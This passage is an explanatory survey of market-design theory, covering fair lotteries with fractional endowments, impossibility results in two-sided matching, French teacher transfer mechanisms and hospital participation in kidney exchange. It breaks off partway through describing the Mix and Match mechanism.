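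### Eating with a guarantee

A designer who gives up truthfulness can keep both the guarantee and SD-efficiency. Yılmaz did this by changing PS for agents who own whole houses. As in PS, everyone eats their favourite available house at the same speed, until an agent is about to lose the guarantee. From then on, only that agent may eat the houses needed to keep the guarantee. Varying the eating speeds can produce every lottery that is both individually rational and SD-efficient. The equal-speed version also rules out justified envy.

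Athanassoglou and Sethuraman extended the procedure to fractional endowments. In the example with split ownership, Ada and Ben finish the loft at time 1/2, when Cleo has eaten half the garden room. Ben owns enough to guarantee him one of his top two rooms, so he needs all of the remaining half, which he would share with Cleo under ordinary PS. Cleo therefore has to join Ada in eating the street room.

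With many agents, it is harder to see when someone's guarantee is in danger, because several agents may have claims on the same group of houses. The procedure checks at every moment whether the shares eaten so far still allow an assignment that meets all the guarantees. This check is a standard network flow problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

The procedure rewards people who overstate the value of what they own. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman give an example with three houses:

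| Agent | Ranking | Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | 99% of b, 1% of c |
| 2 | b, a, c | 99% of a, 1% of c |
| 3 | b, a, c | 1% of a, 1% of b, 98% of c |

If everyone is honest, agent 1 gets a 50.5% chance of a and a 49.5% chance of c, while agents 2 and 3 each get a 50% chance of b. If agent 1 falsely ranks b second, agent 1's chance of a rises to 99%, because the false ranking entitles agent 1 to a 99% chance of getting a or b. Agent 2 is also entitled to a 99% chance of getting one of these houses, and agent 3 to a 2% chance, so the three entitlements use up both houses. Agent 2's chance of b rises from 50% to 98%, while agent 3's falls from 50% to 2%.

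### Envy that nobody can remedy

In the example with split ownership, Cleo envies Ben. She has a half chance of the garden room and a half chance of the street room, while he has a half chance of the garden room and a half chance of the loft, which she prefers to the street room. If they exchanged lotteries, Ben would lose his chance of the loft and fall below what he owns. A wider reshuffle wouldn't help either, because every lottery that meets the guarantees gives Ben the same chances.

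Echenique and colleagues define justified envy using numerical values and reservation utilities, which need not come from endowments. Cleo's envy of Ben is justified if she values his lottery more than her own and her lottery would still give him at least his reservation utility. To defend this definition, they imagine Cleo complaining in court. The simplest remedy she could ask for is to swap lotteries with Ben, but if the swap would leave him below his reservation utility, the organiser can answer that it would violate his rights.

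In their example, two agents have identical endowments, but one still envies the other. There is one copy of object a and two copies each of b and c.

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Owns | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | b | c |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | b | 1/2 a, 1/2 c |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 a, 2/3 c each | 1/6 a, 2/3 b, 1/6 c each |

Agent 1 values its own assignment at 2 and agent 2's at 2.5, so it envies agent 2. The envy is not justified, because agent 2 values agent 1's assignment at only 1 and b at 2. Agent 2 gets part of a because it would be worse off trading b for c alone, whereas agent 1 is happy to make that trade.

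A wider reshuffle could remove the envy here. If agents 3, 4 and 5 each traded their sixth of a for more of c, agents 1 and 2 could each have half of a and half of c. The other three would drop from 2.5 to about 2.33, still well above the 1.33 that their endowments are worth to them. So envy that counts as unjustified can be removed while everyone still gets at least what their endowment is worth, but someone outside the pair has to be made worse off. Echenique and colleagues extend their results to some larger exchanges, in which each agent in a chain takes the assignment of someone they envy and the last agent gets the first one's. This reshuffle is different because agents 3, 4 and 5 would lose by it.

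Agent 1 may also want to pretend to be agent 2. If agent 1 reported agent 2's values, the reshuffled assignment would be efficient, individually rational and free of envy under the reported values, and agent 1 would gain half a point.

One alternative is to rule out all envy between agents with equal endowments. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman show that, with five or more agents, no efficient and individually rational mechanism can always rule out both this envy and justified envy. In their example, agents 1 and 3 have the same endowment, agent 2 owns something else, and all three want the same house most. Treating agents 1 and 3 alike gives each of them half of that house, and agent 2 then has justified envy. Their eating procedure instead gives a quarter to agent 1, a quarter to agent 2 and half to agent 3, so agent 1 envies agent 3 despite their equal endowments. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman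 don't think it's clear which outcome is fairer.

Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient and fair trading algorithms in market design environments*, choose to treat equal owners equally. When several people own a house that others want, all of its remaining owners give up equal amounts of it at each step. Linear equations then determine how much everyone trades, so the organiser doesn't have to decide which overlapping cycle goes first. The method reduces to TTC when each house has a single owner, and to PS when everyone owns an equal share of every house.

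Fractional ownership also weakens the protection of groups. When agents own whole houses, no group would want to withdraw from the TTC assignment. Yu and Zhang (2025), in *The core in the housing market model with fractional endowments*, give an example with four agents in which no assignment has this property. Agents 1 and 2 have the same endowment and the same ranking, and each wants to exchange everything with agent 3, who would be equally happy to trade with either. Agent 3 can't trade its whole endowment with both, so at least one of them doesn't get the full trade and can withdraw with agent 3 to make it. If groups withdraw only when every member strictly gains, there is always an individually rational assignment from which no group would withdraw. In some markets, however, every such assignment leaves some agent envying another with the same endowment.

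### Prices when incomes come from endowments

Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket gives everyone an equal budget, so people who own more than others can end up with less than their endowment is worth to them. For example, the pseudomarket lottery for the three housemates gave Ben 6.33, while his split endowment is worth 9.5 to him. Each person could instead spend the market value of what they own. They could then always buy back their endowment, so nobody would end up worse off.

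But such a market may have no equilibrium prices, as Hylland and Zeckhauser had already noticed. Suppose there are one large room and two identical small rooms, and three people each own a third of every room. Two of them prefer the large room, and the third prefers a small one. There are three rooms for three people, so each must end up with a full unit of housing.

If the large room costs no more than a small one, both people who want it can afford all of it, and demand is too high. If it costs more, the third person would sell their share of it, buy a small room and have money left over. The other two can each afford only the third of the large room they already own. The remaining third stays unsold at every such price, because the only person with spare money doesn't want it.

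Echenique and colleagues solve this by making incomes depend on prices in a different way. For each set of prices, everyone gets the same basic income, with two exceptions:

- If the basic income is too low to buy a lottery worth an agent's reservation utility, the agent gets exactly enough to buy one.
- If the basic income is more than an agent needs to buy the best possible lottery, the agent gets only what that lottery costs.

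The organiser sets the basic income so that the incomes add up to the value of the objects. In the example, suppose the large room costs 1 and the small rooms are free. The third person needs no money to get a small room and so receives none. The other two receive 1/2 each, and each buys half of the time in the large room and spends the other half in a small one. The market clears, and both get more time in the large room than they started with.

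This rule also prevents justified envy. Suppose Cleo envies Ben. She would have bought his lottery if she could have afforded it, so he must have a higher income. Since she can't yet afford her favorite lottery, Ben can have more only if he needs it for his guarantee, and then his income is exactly the minimum cost of that guarantee. Cleo's lottery costs less than this, so it must be worth less to Ben than his reservation utility.

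Echenique and colleagues prove two theorems on when fair outcomes exist and when prices like these can support them. Both theorems assume that utility is continuous, that more of an object is always better, and that at least one individually rational allocation exists.

Theorem 1 doesn't require prices. If utility functions are concave, so that mixing two bundles is never worse than the average of the two, then:

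- for any margin of error, however small, some allocation is individually rational, efficient and free of justified envy to within that margin;
- some allocation is exactly individually rational and has no strong justified envy, and no other allocation would make every agent strictly better off.

Envy is strong and justified if a swap would leave the other agent strictly above their reservation utility. If utilities are linear, as expected utility is, the allocation in the second case can also be fully Pareto efficient.

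Theorem 2 adds prices, and rules out all justified envy. It needs only quasi-concave utility, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. But at least one of these conditions must also hold:

- every agent is able to consume more than the total supply of all the objects;
- a bundle that lacks any of the objects is worth no more than nothing at all, and every agent's reservation utility is higher than that;
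- all agents have the same favourite object, and some individually rational allocation gives everyone a positive amount of every object.

When each person needs one room and cares about expected utility, the first two conditions fail, leaving only the third, which requires everyone to agree on the best room. The three people with the large room don't agree, so the theorem doesn't guarantee suitable prices for them, although such prices exist. For most housing problems, then, Theorem 1 guarantees a fair and efficient lottery but not prices that support it. Neither theorem covers honest reporting, and Aziz's result suggests it will be hard to achieve.

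### Which endowments cause the conflict

If everyone owns a whole house, the conflict disappears, but the designer is left with only one mechanism. Donthu and colleagues found that TTC is the only solution even when lotteries are allowed. Their result requires far fewer possible rankings than Ma's original theorem, as long as an agent can rank any house first and any other second. With ten houses, 90 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings can be enough. The result also holds with ex post efficiency in place of SD-efficiency. So no truthful mechanism that is efficient and protects owners can use a lottery between the two trades open to the four homeowners, which would have given Gita a chance of Dan's house.

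*On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (Sreedurga, Narahari and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, presents whole ownership as a first step towards avoiding the impossibility by restricting what people can own. Some split endowments also avoid it. If two people share two houses, they can keep their shares when they want the same house and trade when they don't, so that each gets all of the house they prefer. Neither can gain by lying.

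Nobody has yet worked out which endowments allow all three properties. Donthu and colleagues ask whether the impossibility extends to every endowment that consists strictly of chances and, if not, which are exceptions. They also ask whether the three properties could be achieved together under Ekici's weaker form of efficiency, which requires only that no two agents could both gain by trading with each other.

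## Can both sides of a market be protected?

The guarantees so far protect the people who receive rooms, houses or school places. When an organiser matches doctors with hospitals, a hospital may also prefer leaving a post empty to hiring a certain doctor. Individual rationality (IR) in a two-sided market therefore means that nobody on either side gets a partner they like less than having no partner.

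Economists usually require more than individual rationality (IR). *An Impossibility Theorem in Matching Problems* (Takagi and Serizawa, 2006) defines a blocking pair as two participants who prefer each other to their assigned partners. A matching is stable if it is individually rational and no pair blocks it. Stability includes IR because a doctor with an unacceptable post can leave alone, just as a blocking pair can leave together.

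### Deferred acceptance with refusals

Suppose three doctors apply to two hospitals with one post each. The lists include only acceptable partners.

| | Acceptable partners, best first |
|---|---|
| Hana | North, South |
| Ivo | North |
| Jude | South, North |
| North Hospital | Hana, Ivo, Jude |
| South Hospital | Hana, Ivo |

Ivo would rather do research than work at South, and South would rather leave its post empty than hire Jude. Deferred acceptance takes two steps:

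1. Hana and Ivo apply to North, and Jude applies to South. North holds Hana's application and rejects Ivo. South rejects Jude, even though nobody else has applied.
2. Jude applies to North, which prefers Hana and rejects him. Ivo makes no more applications.

Hana gets the job at North, while South's post stays empty and two doctors go unmatched. The matching is still stable. Ivo and Jude would both like Hana's job, but North prefers her. South would hire Hana or Ivo, but Hana prefers North and Ivo prefers research. Filling South's post would make either South or one of the doctors worse off.

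Mechanisms designed for one side don't protect the other. If the doctors chose posts under random serial dictatorship (RSD), Jude would take the post at South in five of the six possible orders. Top trading cycles (TTC) can do similar harm when people already have jobs. If a senior doctor at one hospital and a trainee at another want each other's posts, TTC swaps them, even if the first hospital prefers the senior doctor.

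An organiser could repair RSD by letting doctors choose only among hospitals that are willing to hire them. The doctors would still have no reason to lie, but the hospitals might have one.

### Why refusing a partner can pay

Take just Hana and Ivo, with new preferences. Everyone now prefers either partner to none.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | North | South |
| Ivo | South | North |
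| North Hospital | Ivo | Hana |
| South Hospital | Hana | Ivo |

If the doctors choose in turn, they get their first choices and the hospitals get their second. Suppose Hana chooses first, and North falsely says that she is unacceptable. She has to take South, so North gets Ivo, the doctor it wanted.

The lie fails if Ivo chooses first, because he takes South, leaving Hana and North unmatched. But if North really does find Hana unacceptable, South can gain by refusing Ivo, who then has to take North and leave South for Hana.

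No other mechanism avoids the problem. Alcalde and Barberà proved in 1994 that, with at least two agents on each side, no mechanism is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof for everyone. With the preferences in the table, only two matchings are efficient and individually rational: the one that gives both doctors their first choice and the one that gives both hospitals theirs. Suppose the mechanism chooses the doctors' favourite. If North refuses Hana, the mechanism again has only two options:

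- It can choose the hospitals' favourite matching, which rewards North's lie.
- It can send Ivo to South and leave Hana and North unmatched. In that case, if North's refusal is honest, South can gain by refusing Ivo, because the hospitals' favourite is then the only efficient matching left.

If the mechanism starts from the hospitals' favourite matching, the doctors can use the same tactic.

Alcalde and Barberà's theorem strengthens an earlier one. Roth showed in 1982 that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof on both sides, as *Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences* (2025) recounts. In the example above, Hana and South would rather have each other, so a stable mechanism can't use the second option, and North's lie always works. Every stable matching is efficient when preferences are strict, so Roth's theorem left open whether an efficient but unstable mechanism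 could do better.

Deferred acceptance does prevent the side that applies from gaining by lying about its preferences. If doctors apply, hospitals can still sometimes gain by lying. Protecting only the applicants may be enough when a law or a lottery sets the other side's rankings.

Takagi and Serizawa weakened the efficiency requirement and found a strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism that gives everyone their first choice when all first choices are mutual. But if any first choice isn't mutual, the mechanism forms at most one match and leaves everyone else single.

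A more reasonable mechanism would at least match any two people who are each other's first choice, and let anyone whose first choice is to be single stay single. Takagi and Serizawa prove that no strategy-proof mechanism can always do this. Their proof uses the same preferences as the table. If the mechanism leaves Hana unmatched, for example, she can claim that South is her favourite. South's favourite is Hana, so the mechanism then has to match them.

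A one-sided market always has a lottery that is both envy-free and efficient, but Tröbst and Vazirani show that a two-sided market may have none, even if every agent's values are all 0, 1 or 2.

### When the core has more than one outcome

When each person owns one house, TTC has all three of the properties that conflict here. *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores* (Sönmez, 1999) traces the difference between the two markets to the core, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by withdrawing. Its model covers both kinds of market. Each agent starts with some indivisible goods, and the organiser can carry out certain reallocations of them. In a two-sided market, each agent starts out owning only themselves, so keeping that endowment means staying single. With strict preferences, the core then consists of the stable matchings.

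By Sönmez's theorem, introduced in the discussion of TTC, a mechanism can have all three properties only if, for all possible preferences, every agent is indifferent among all the outcomes in the core. Such a mechanism must also choose a core outcome whenever one exists. In the example with two doctors and two hospitals, the core contains both the doctors' favourite matching and the hospitals' favourite. None of the four participants is indifferent between these two matchings, so no mechanism can have all three properties.

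The theorem has two conditions:

- Agents are indifferent between an outcome and their endowment only if they keep exactly that endowment.
- For any outcome an agent finds acceptable, the agent could have preferences that put the endowment directly below it, without changing which outcomes are better or worse than that one.

When North refused Hana, it moved its outside option to just below Ivo, which relied on the second condition. The proof makes the same move for every agent and then restores the true preferences one agent at a time, as in the argument that there is no alternative to TTC. These steps work for any core outcome, and show that the mechanism must choose that outcome or one that every agent likes equally well. So if any agent valued two core outcomes differently, there would be a contradiction.

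Sönmez uses the theorem to show that no mechanism has all three properties in several other problems, including pairing at least four people as roommates and dividing at least three people into groups when they care who else is in their group. *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited* (Ehlers, 2018) extends the result to agents who also care what others receive, using a version of the core in which everyone outside the withdrawing group gets their endowment back.

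Everyone being indifferent among all core outcomes doesn't guarantee that a truthful mechanism exists. Sönmez shows that choosing from the core is strategy-proof if, in addition, the core is never empty and every outcome outside the core can be blocked by some group using a core outcome. According to *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*, a sufficiently rich set of possible preferences can replace the blocking condition.

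Some markets avoid the conflict. In 1996 Sönmez showed that college admissions can combine all three properties if and only if every college has unlimited places. Such a college never has to choose between two students, so it can't get a better one by refusing another. The conflict can also disappear if people only divide partners into acceptable and unacceptable ones. North had a reason to refuse Hana only because it preferred Ivo, and it would have no such preference if it found both acceptable. Manjunath and Westkamp (2025), in *Marginal Mechanisms For Balanced Exchange*, cite a 2004 result by Bogomolnaia and Moulin that stability and strategy-proofness are compatible for both sides with such two-way divisions.

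### Trading several objects

Sönmez's theorem also rules out having all three properties together in exchanges where at least one person owns more than one object and people have strict preferences over bundles. Suppose Kim owns a tent and a bicycle, and Lena owns a kayak. Kim would trade either the tent or the bicycle for the kayak, but not both, and would rather give up the bicycle. Lena would accept either one but prefers the tent. Both one-for-one trades are in the core.

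If the mechanism gives Lena the bicycle, she can claim that she prefers her kayak to the bicycle. The only efficient trade left then gives her the tent. If the mechanism gives Lena the tent instead, Kim can claim that the kayak isn't worth the tent to her, and Kim will then give up only the bicycle.

People who own several objects may also have to rank a great many bundles. Manjunath and Westkamp point out that if ten people own three objects each, and everyone is to end up with three, each person could receive any of 4,060 bundles. A designer might instead ask them to rank single objects. The designer can infer some preferences over bundles from these rankings if preferences are responsive, meaning that replacing one object in a bundle with a better one always improves the bundle. But the designer can't infer whether a gain on one object makes up for a loss on another.

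This can make it impossible to be sure of both IR and efficiency. In an example by Manjunath and Westkamp, two people own two objects each and rank all four the same way. Here the objects are pieces of furniture, with values added:

| | Piano | Desk | Chair | Lamp | Owns | Value of own pair | Value of other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | Piano, lamp | 10 | 17 |
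| Noel | 20 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Desk, chair | 9 | 20 |

A designer who sees just the rankings can guarantee IR for both only by letting them keep what they have. At these values, however, both would gain by exchanging everything. If Noel had Mara's values, his ranking would be the same, so the designer couldn't tell the difference, but the exchange would leave him seven points worse off.

Manjunath and Westkamp give an exact test for when rankings are enough to guarantee IR. For each object an agent originally owns, the new bundle must contain at least as many objects ranked at or above it as the original bundle does. The test resembles stochastic dominance, but it compares numbers of objects instead of probabilities.

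Manjunath and Westkamp then ask which rankings, with ties allowed, always let a designer guarantee both IR and efficiency. With at least three agents who own at least four objects each, agents must rank all their own objects in their top two groups of equally good objects. Manjunath and Westkamp call objects in the first group attractive and those in the second bearable. Agents may rank other people's objects below bearable, but they never receive those objects.

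For such preferences, Manjunath and Westkamp construct a form of serial dictatorship. The organiser starts with all the assignments that pass the IR test. Each agent in turn keeps only those that give it as many attractive objects as possible. The organiser waits until an agent can't gain any additional attractive objects before asking which of the others' objects that agent finds bearable.

A mechanism can be individually rational, efficient and strategy-proof only under a further restriction, that agents never find anyone else's objects merely bearable. This holds even if the designer knows how agents rank whole bundles. Without that restriction, agents in the serial dictatorship still can't gain by shortening their list of acceptable objects, which was Lena's tactic, and no profitable lie is obvious in the sense that Troyan uses for rank minimisation.

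### Teachers who can keep their posts

When a teacher applies for a transfer, the teacher already has a post and the school already has a teacher, so both have something to lose. *The Design of Teacher Assignment* (Combe, Tercieux and Terrier, 2018) studies this problem in France, where the state assigns about 400,000 public school teachers and tenured teachers have the right to stay where they are. Teachers who want to move apply first to one of 31 regions and then to schools within it.

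A points system ranks the applicants, with extra points for factors such as seniority, disability, time spent apart from a spouse, and service in a disadvantaged school. The law sets these priorities, so schools can't misreport them, and a mechanism has to be strategy-proof only for teachers. Combe and colleagues treat the priorities as the schools' preferences because they reflect what the administration wants for each school.

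In 2013, about 17,000 tenured teachers asked for a new assignment, and only 40.9% got one. Many teachers who don't get the region they want resign or ask for a year off, so protecting their current posts isn't always enough to keep them in the system.

France uses a version of deferred acceptance in which each school's current teachers move to the top of its priority list. Teachers who apply to their own school then can't lose their post to an outsider. The adjustment can also block moves that would harm nobody, as in this example with one post per school:

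| Teacher | Current school | Ranking of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | Hill | Park, Hill, Quarry |
| Omar | Park | Hill, Park, Quarry |
| Petra | Quarry | Hill, Park, Quarry |

Petra has the most points at every school. By law, Omar ranks above Nora at Hill, and Nora ranks above Omar at Park. The adjustment changes Hill's list to Nora, Petra, Omar, and Park's list to Omar, Petra, Nora.

1. Nora applies to Park, while Omar and Petra apply to Hill. Hill holds Petra's application and rejects Omar.
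2. Omar applies to Park, his own school, which now rejects Nora.
3. Nora applies to Hill, her own school, which now rejects Petra.
4. Petra applies to Park, which keeps Omar, and then returns to Quarry.

Nobody moves, although Nora and Omar want each other's posts and a swap would give each school a teacher with higher legal priority. Petra's applications prevent the swap but gain her nothing. Combe and colleagues show that the same thing happens with any number of teachers if the teacher every school ranks first has the post everybody likes least.

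Under the legal priorities, four pairs of a teacher and a school would currently rather have each other than their present matches: Petra with Hill, Petra with Park, Omar with Hill, and Nora with Park. The swap would leave only the two pairs that include Petra. An argument for blocking it is that Petra wanted the post at Hill and had more points than Omar, but she already has the same complaint about Nora, who is there now. No mechanism can always remove such complaints while letting teachers keep their posts.

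### Exchanges that schools would accept

Combe and colleagues' alternative, block exchange, starts from the current assignment. A teacher can ask for a colleague's post only if they prefer it to their own and have higher priority there than the colleague. When these requests form a cycle, everyone in it moves, and the organiser repeats this until no cycles are left. Each school that loses a teacher gets one with higher priority, so the mechanism is individually rational for both sides.

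A teacher may belong to several cycles at once, and some ways of choosing between the cycles let a teacher gain by lying, as Eve could in the housing market. A teacher who would otherwise get their second choice can sometimes get their favourite post by claiming that the second choice is unacceptable.

The teacher-optimal version avoids this. Teachers ask only for their favourite post among those they could claim, including their own, and leave the market when they are part of a cycle. This makes the mechanism strategy-proof for teachers. When each school has one post, it is the only mechanism that is strategy-proof for teachers and also individually rational and efficient for both sides together. If every school ranked its current teacher last, the mechanism would be the same as TTC, so this uniqueness result generalises Ma's.

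Protecting schools in this way restricts who can leave. Petra has to stay at Quarry because nobody wants to replace her, and even a willing replacement would need more points than she has. Combe and colleagues also study a version that drops the protection for schools but requires each exchange to reduce the set of justified complaints. It allows more moves, but no mechanism of this kind is strategy-proof.

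Combe and colleagues used the lists that teachers submitted in France to estimate how many would move under each system. Their mechanisms more than doubled the number of movers compared with adjusted deferred acceptance, and the number of teachers with no justified complaint about any post rose by 49%. In 30 of the 49 subjects they examined, which cover 95.9% of the teachers, another assignment could have improved on the adjusted mechanism's for both teachers and schools while reducing complaints.

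The later published version of *The Design of Teacher Assignment* estimates teachers' preferences and finds that the number of movers more than triples. The gain is large in both versions, but its size depends on the analysis. IPP's *How can we improve teachers mobility*, a policy brief on the French system, describes one alternative procedure that would raise the number of teachers who get a new post by more than 30%.

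The theoretical model has no vacancies or newcomers, but Combe and colleagues argue that vacancies would not remove the problem. Teachers like Petra could take an empty post and stop blocking others' moves. However, teachers tend to want the same schools, so the open posts there soon fill up and the remaining high-priority teachers block moves as before. Simulations with vacancies and newcomers supported this argument.

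A bigger concern, raised in the IPP brief, is that more mobility without safeguards could increase the already high share of young teachers in disadvantaged districts. Block exchange limits this risk because a teacher can leave only if someone with higher priority replaces them, and priority depends partly on seniority. In the 2018 estimates, all the proposed mechanisms reduced the share of inexperienced teachers in disadvantaged regions.

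Combe, Dur and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design for Distributional Objectives in (Re)assignment*, make the distribution of teachers' experience an explicit goal. Their mechanism is strategy-proof and improves on the current assignment for both individual teachers and the distribution. In French data, it narrowed the experience gap between regions more than the current mechanism did, and teachers were better off on average.

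## What does a guarantee to hospitals cost in kidney exchange?

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who wants to give them a kidney but can't, because the donor's blood or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. Two such pairs can sometimes swap, with each donor giving a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three pairs can do the same in a cycle. The operations in a cycle normally happen at the same time, so that no pair gives a kidney and then fails to receive one. A three-way exchange therefore needs six operating rooms and surgical teams, and programmes usually don't allow longer cycles. Chains, which start with a donor who has no particular recipient in mind, can be longer.

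The first exchange in the United States, in 2000, involved two patient-donor pairs from the same hospital. Now hospitals can report their pairs to a clearinghouse, which looks for exchanges among all the reported pairs. Each hospital decides which pairs to report, so it has to want to take part. Almost every country forbids payment for kidneys, so a clearinghouse can't pay hospitals to report their pairs.

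Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, assume that a hospital cares about how many of its own patients get a kidney. Its outside option is then the largest number of patients it could match using only its own patient-donor pairs. This number is the same whether the hospital leaves alone or the whole scheme collapses, because it keeps its pairs either way. A matching is individually rational (IR) if every hospital gets at least as many transplants as its outside option.

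This protects the hospital's total number of transplants, but not each patient. Someone who would have received a kidney in an internal exchange may go without while another patient at the same hospital gets one. Ashlagi and Roth also consider a stronger guarantee, which covers every patient the hospital could have matched internally, and their positive results hold for it too.

### Six transplants or three

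Blum, Caragiannis and colleagues (2016), in *Opting Into Optimal Matchings*, use an example with seven pairs, in which only three exchanges are possible:

- pairs 1, 2 and 5;
- pairs 3, 4 and 7;
- pairs 2, 3 and 6.

Suppose Lakeside Hospital has pairs 2, 3 and 6, and Hilltop Hospital has the other four. The third exchange overlaps with both of the others, so the clearinghouse can carry out either the first two or the third.

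| | Lakeside | Hilltop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two exchanges | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Third exchange | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Lakeside gets two transplants from the first two exchanges, but it could get three by carrying out the third on its own. The only individually rational matching produces half as many transplants in total as the first two exchanges. A lottery over matchings wouldn't help, because Lakeside can never get more than three transplants, so any chance of getting two would bring its average below three.

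Ashlagi and Roth prove that this is the worst case when exchanges involve at most three pairs. If the limit is k pairs, some individually rational matching always achieves at least 1/(k − 1) of the largest possible number of transplants. One can be found by starting with each hospital's best internal matching and adding transplants, without dropping any patient, until no more can be added. Consider an exchange of size l in the result. The largest matching can't include all l of its members in separate exchanges of their own, because switching to those exchanges would have kept every patient and added more. At most l − 1 of them can be in separate exchanges, which match at most (l − 1)k patients in place of l. The ratio l/((l − 1)k) is lowest when l = k, where it equals 1/(k − 1).

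If only two-way swaps are possible, the guarantee doesn't reduce the total number of transplants. Whenever a set of swaps isn't the largest possible, there is a chain of patient-donor pairs that starts and ends with an unmatched pair. Each pair in the chain can swap with the next, and every second link is a current swap. Replacing those swaps with the other links matches two more patients and keeps everyone who was already matched. A clearinghouse can therefore start from the hospitals' internal matchings and repeat this step until it reaches the largest total.

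### Why the cost is small in large pools

A type O donor can give to patients of any blood type, but a type O patient can receive only from a type O donor. A pair with a type A patient and a type O donor (an A–O pair) therefore needs an exchange only if their tissue types clash, while a pair with a type O patient and a type A donor (an O–A pair) always needs one. As a result, the pool contains many more O–A pairs than A–O pairs, and which O–A patients get a kidney depends on how the clearinghouse uses the few A–O pairs.

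A hospital with two A–O pairs might swap kidneys between them, for two transplants. If each pair were matched with an O–A pair instead, there would be four. The clearinghouse has to give the hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange internally, but it doesn't have to use the same exchanges. In a large pool, it can usually make the better matches and still give the hospital two or more transplants.

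Ashlagi and Roth prove that, in almost every large random pool, some individually rational matching comes within about 1% of the largest. Most of the loss involves pairs with an AB patient and an O donor (AB–O). The largest matching puts each of these pairs in a three-way exchange and leaves all the O–AB pairs unmatched. But a hospital may be able to swap an AB–O pair with an O–AB pair of its own, and honouring that swap can produce two transplants instead of three.

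The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- There are many hospitals, and their size has an upper limit.
- For each hard-to-match type, such as O–A, a hospital can on average match fewer pairs internally than it has pairs of the opposite type, such as A–O. In simulations this held for hospitals with up to at least 70 pairs, and no hospital had ever enrolled more than ten in a month with either of two large American programmes.
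- The average patient's tissue type is incompatible with fewer than half of donors, and type O blood is less than one and a half times as common as type A.
- The chance that a given donor and patient are compatible doesn't shrink towards zero as the pool grows.

Under the last assumption, each patient in a large pool has many possible donors. Real pools contain many highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, and Ashlagi and Roth acknowledge that their limit results describe such pools poorly. These patients make up a large share of the pool partly because hospitals withhold pairs that are easier to match.

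To test smaller pools, Ashlagi and Roth drew patients and donors at random from American data on blood types and sensitisation, discarded compatible pairs, and gave each hospital ten pairs on average. They ran 500 trials for each number of hospitals and allowed exchanges of up to three pairs. In the last column below, every hospital first matches as many of its pairs as it can internally and reports only the rest.

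| Hospitals | Largest matching | Largest IR matching | Hospitals withhold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 44.8 |
| 12 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| 14 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 |

The guarantee reduces the number of transplants by less than one, while withholding reduces it by between seven and twelve. But this comparison favors the guarantee, because the figures in the middle column are based on the assumption that hospitals respond to it by reporting all their pairs.

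### Joining with only the difficult pairs

Individual rationality guarantees that a hospital does at least as well by submitting all its pairs as by staying out, but the hospital may do better still by submitting some and holding others back. Ashlagi and Roth give an example of a hospital with one A–O pair and two O–A pairs, which can match the A–O pair with either O–A pair. Six other hospitals have one pair each, two of them A–O and four O–A. The clearinghouse chooses by lot which O–A pairs to match with the A–O pairs.

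Suppose the mechanism guarantees the hospital the two transplants it could arrange alone. If the hospital reports all three pairs, its A–O pair and one of its O–A pairs are sure to be matched. Its other O–A pair competes with four other pairs for the two remaining places, so the hospital expects 2.4 transplants.

If the hospital hides the A–O pair, its two O–A pairs compete with the four rivals for two places. With probability 8/15, exactly one of its pairs gets a place, and the hospital matches the other with the hidden A–O pair, for a total of three transplants. Otherwise it gets two. Its expected total is about 2.53, so it does better by hiding the pair despite the guarantee.

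Ashlagi and Roth's Bonus Mechanism changes the lottery by giving the hospital one ticket for each O–A pair it reports. The hospital keeps both tickets even though one pair already has a guaranteed place. If either ticket wins, the other pair gets a place too. This raises the other pair's chance from 2/5 to 3/5 and the hospital's expected total to 2.6, slightly more than it would get by hiding the A–O pair.

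In a large random pool, a hospital that expects the others to report honestly can gain almost nothing by withholding pairs from this mechanism. The proof requires a stricter limit on hospital size. In simulations, hospitals with up to 30 pairs, and possibly larger ones, met this limit. The efficiency loss is again about 1%.

### What full honesty costs in the worst case

The Bonus Mechanism makes honesty nearly optimal on average. Strategy-proofness would require that no hospital could gain by hiding pairs, whatever pairs the others have. It implies IR, since staying out amounts to hiding every pair. In unpublished notes from 2007, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver showed that no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the largest matching, even if only two-way swaps are possible. *Mix and match* (Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues, 2013) uses their example to measure the loss.

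Seven pairs form a line, and each can swap only with its neighbours. Lakeside now has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and Hilltop has 2, 3 and 7. Seven is odd, so at least one pair goes unmatched.

Suppose the unmatched pair belongs to Lakeside, which therefore gets at most three transplants. Lakeside could hide pairs 5 and 6 and swap them internally. The clearinghouse would then see pairs 1 to 4 in a line, with pair 7 on its own. If it made both possible swaps, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, Lakeside would have four transplants. To remove the incentive to hide pairs, a deterministic mechanism must make only one swap when it sees those pairs, although two are possible. If the unmatched pair belongs to Hilltop, the same argument applies when Hilltop hides pairs 2 and 3. No deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can therefore guarantee more than half of the largest matching.

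A lottery can do better. The two hospitals together get at most six transplants from the full line, so either Lakeside averages at most 3.5 or Hilltop averages at most 2.5. Take the first case, and let q be the chance that the mechanism makes both swaps when Lakeside hides pairs 5 and 6. Lakeside gets four transplants if both swaps are made and at least two otherwise, so it averages at least 2 + 2q. This can't exceed 3.5, so q is at most 3/4, and the expected number of swaps is at most 7/4 when two are possible. The second case gives the same limit, so a randomised mechanism must fall short by a factor of at least 8/7.

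The Mix and Match mechanism, which handles two-way swaps, works as follows:

1. Flip a coin for each hospital to put it in one of two groups.
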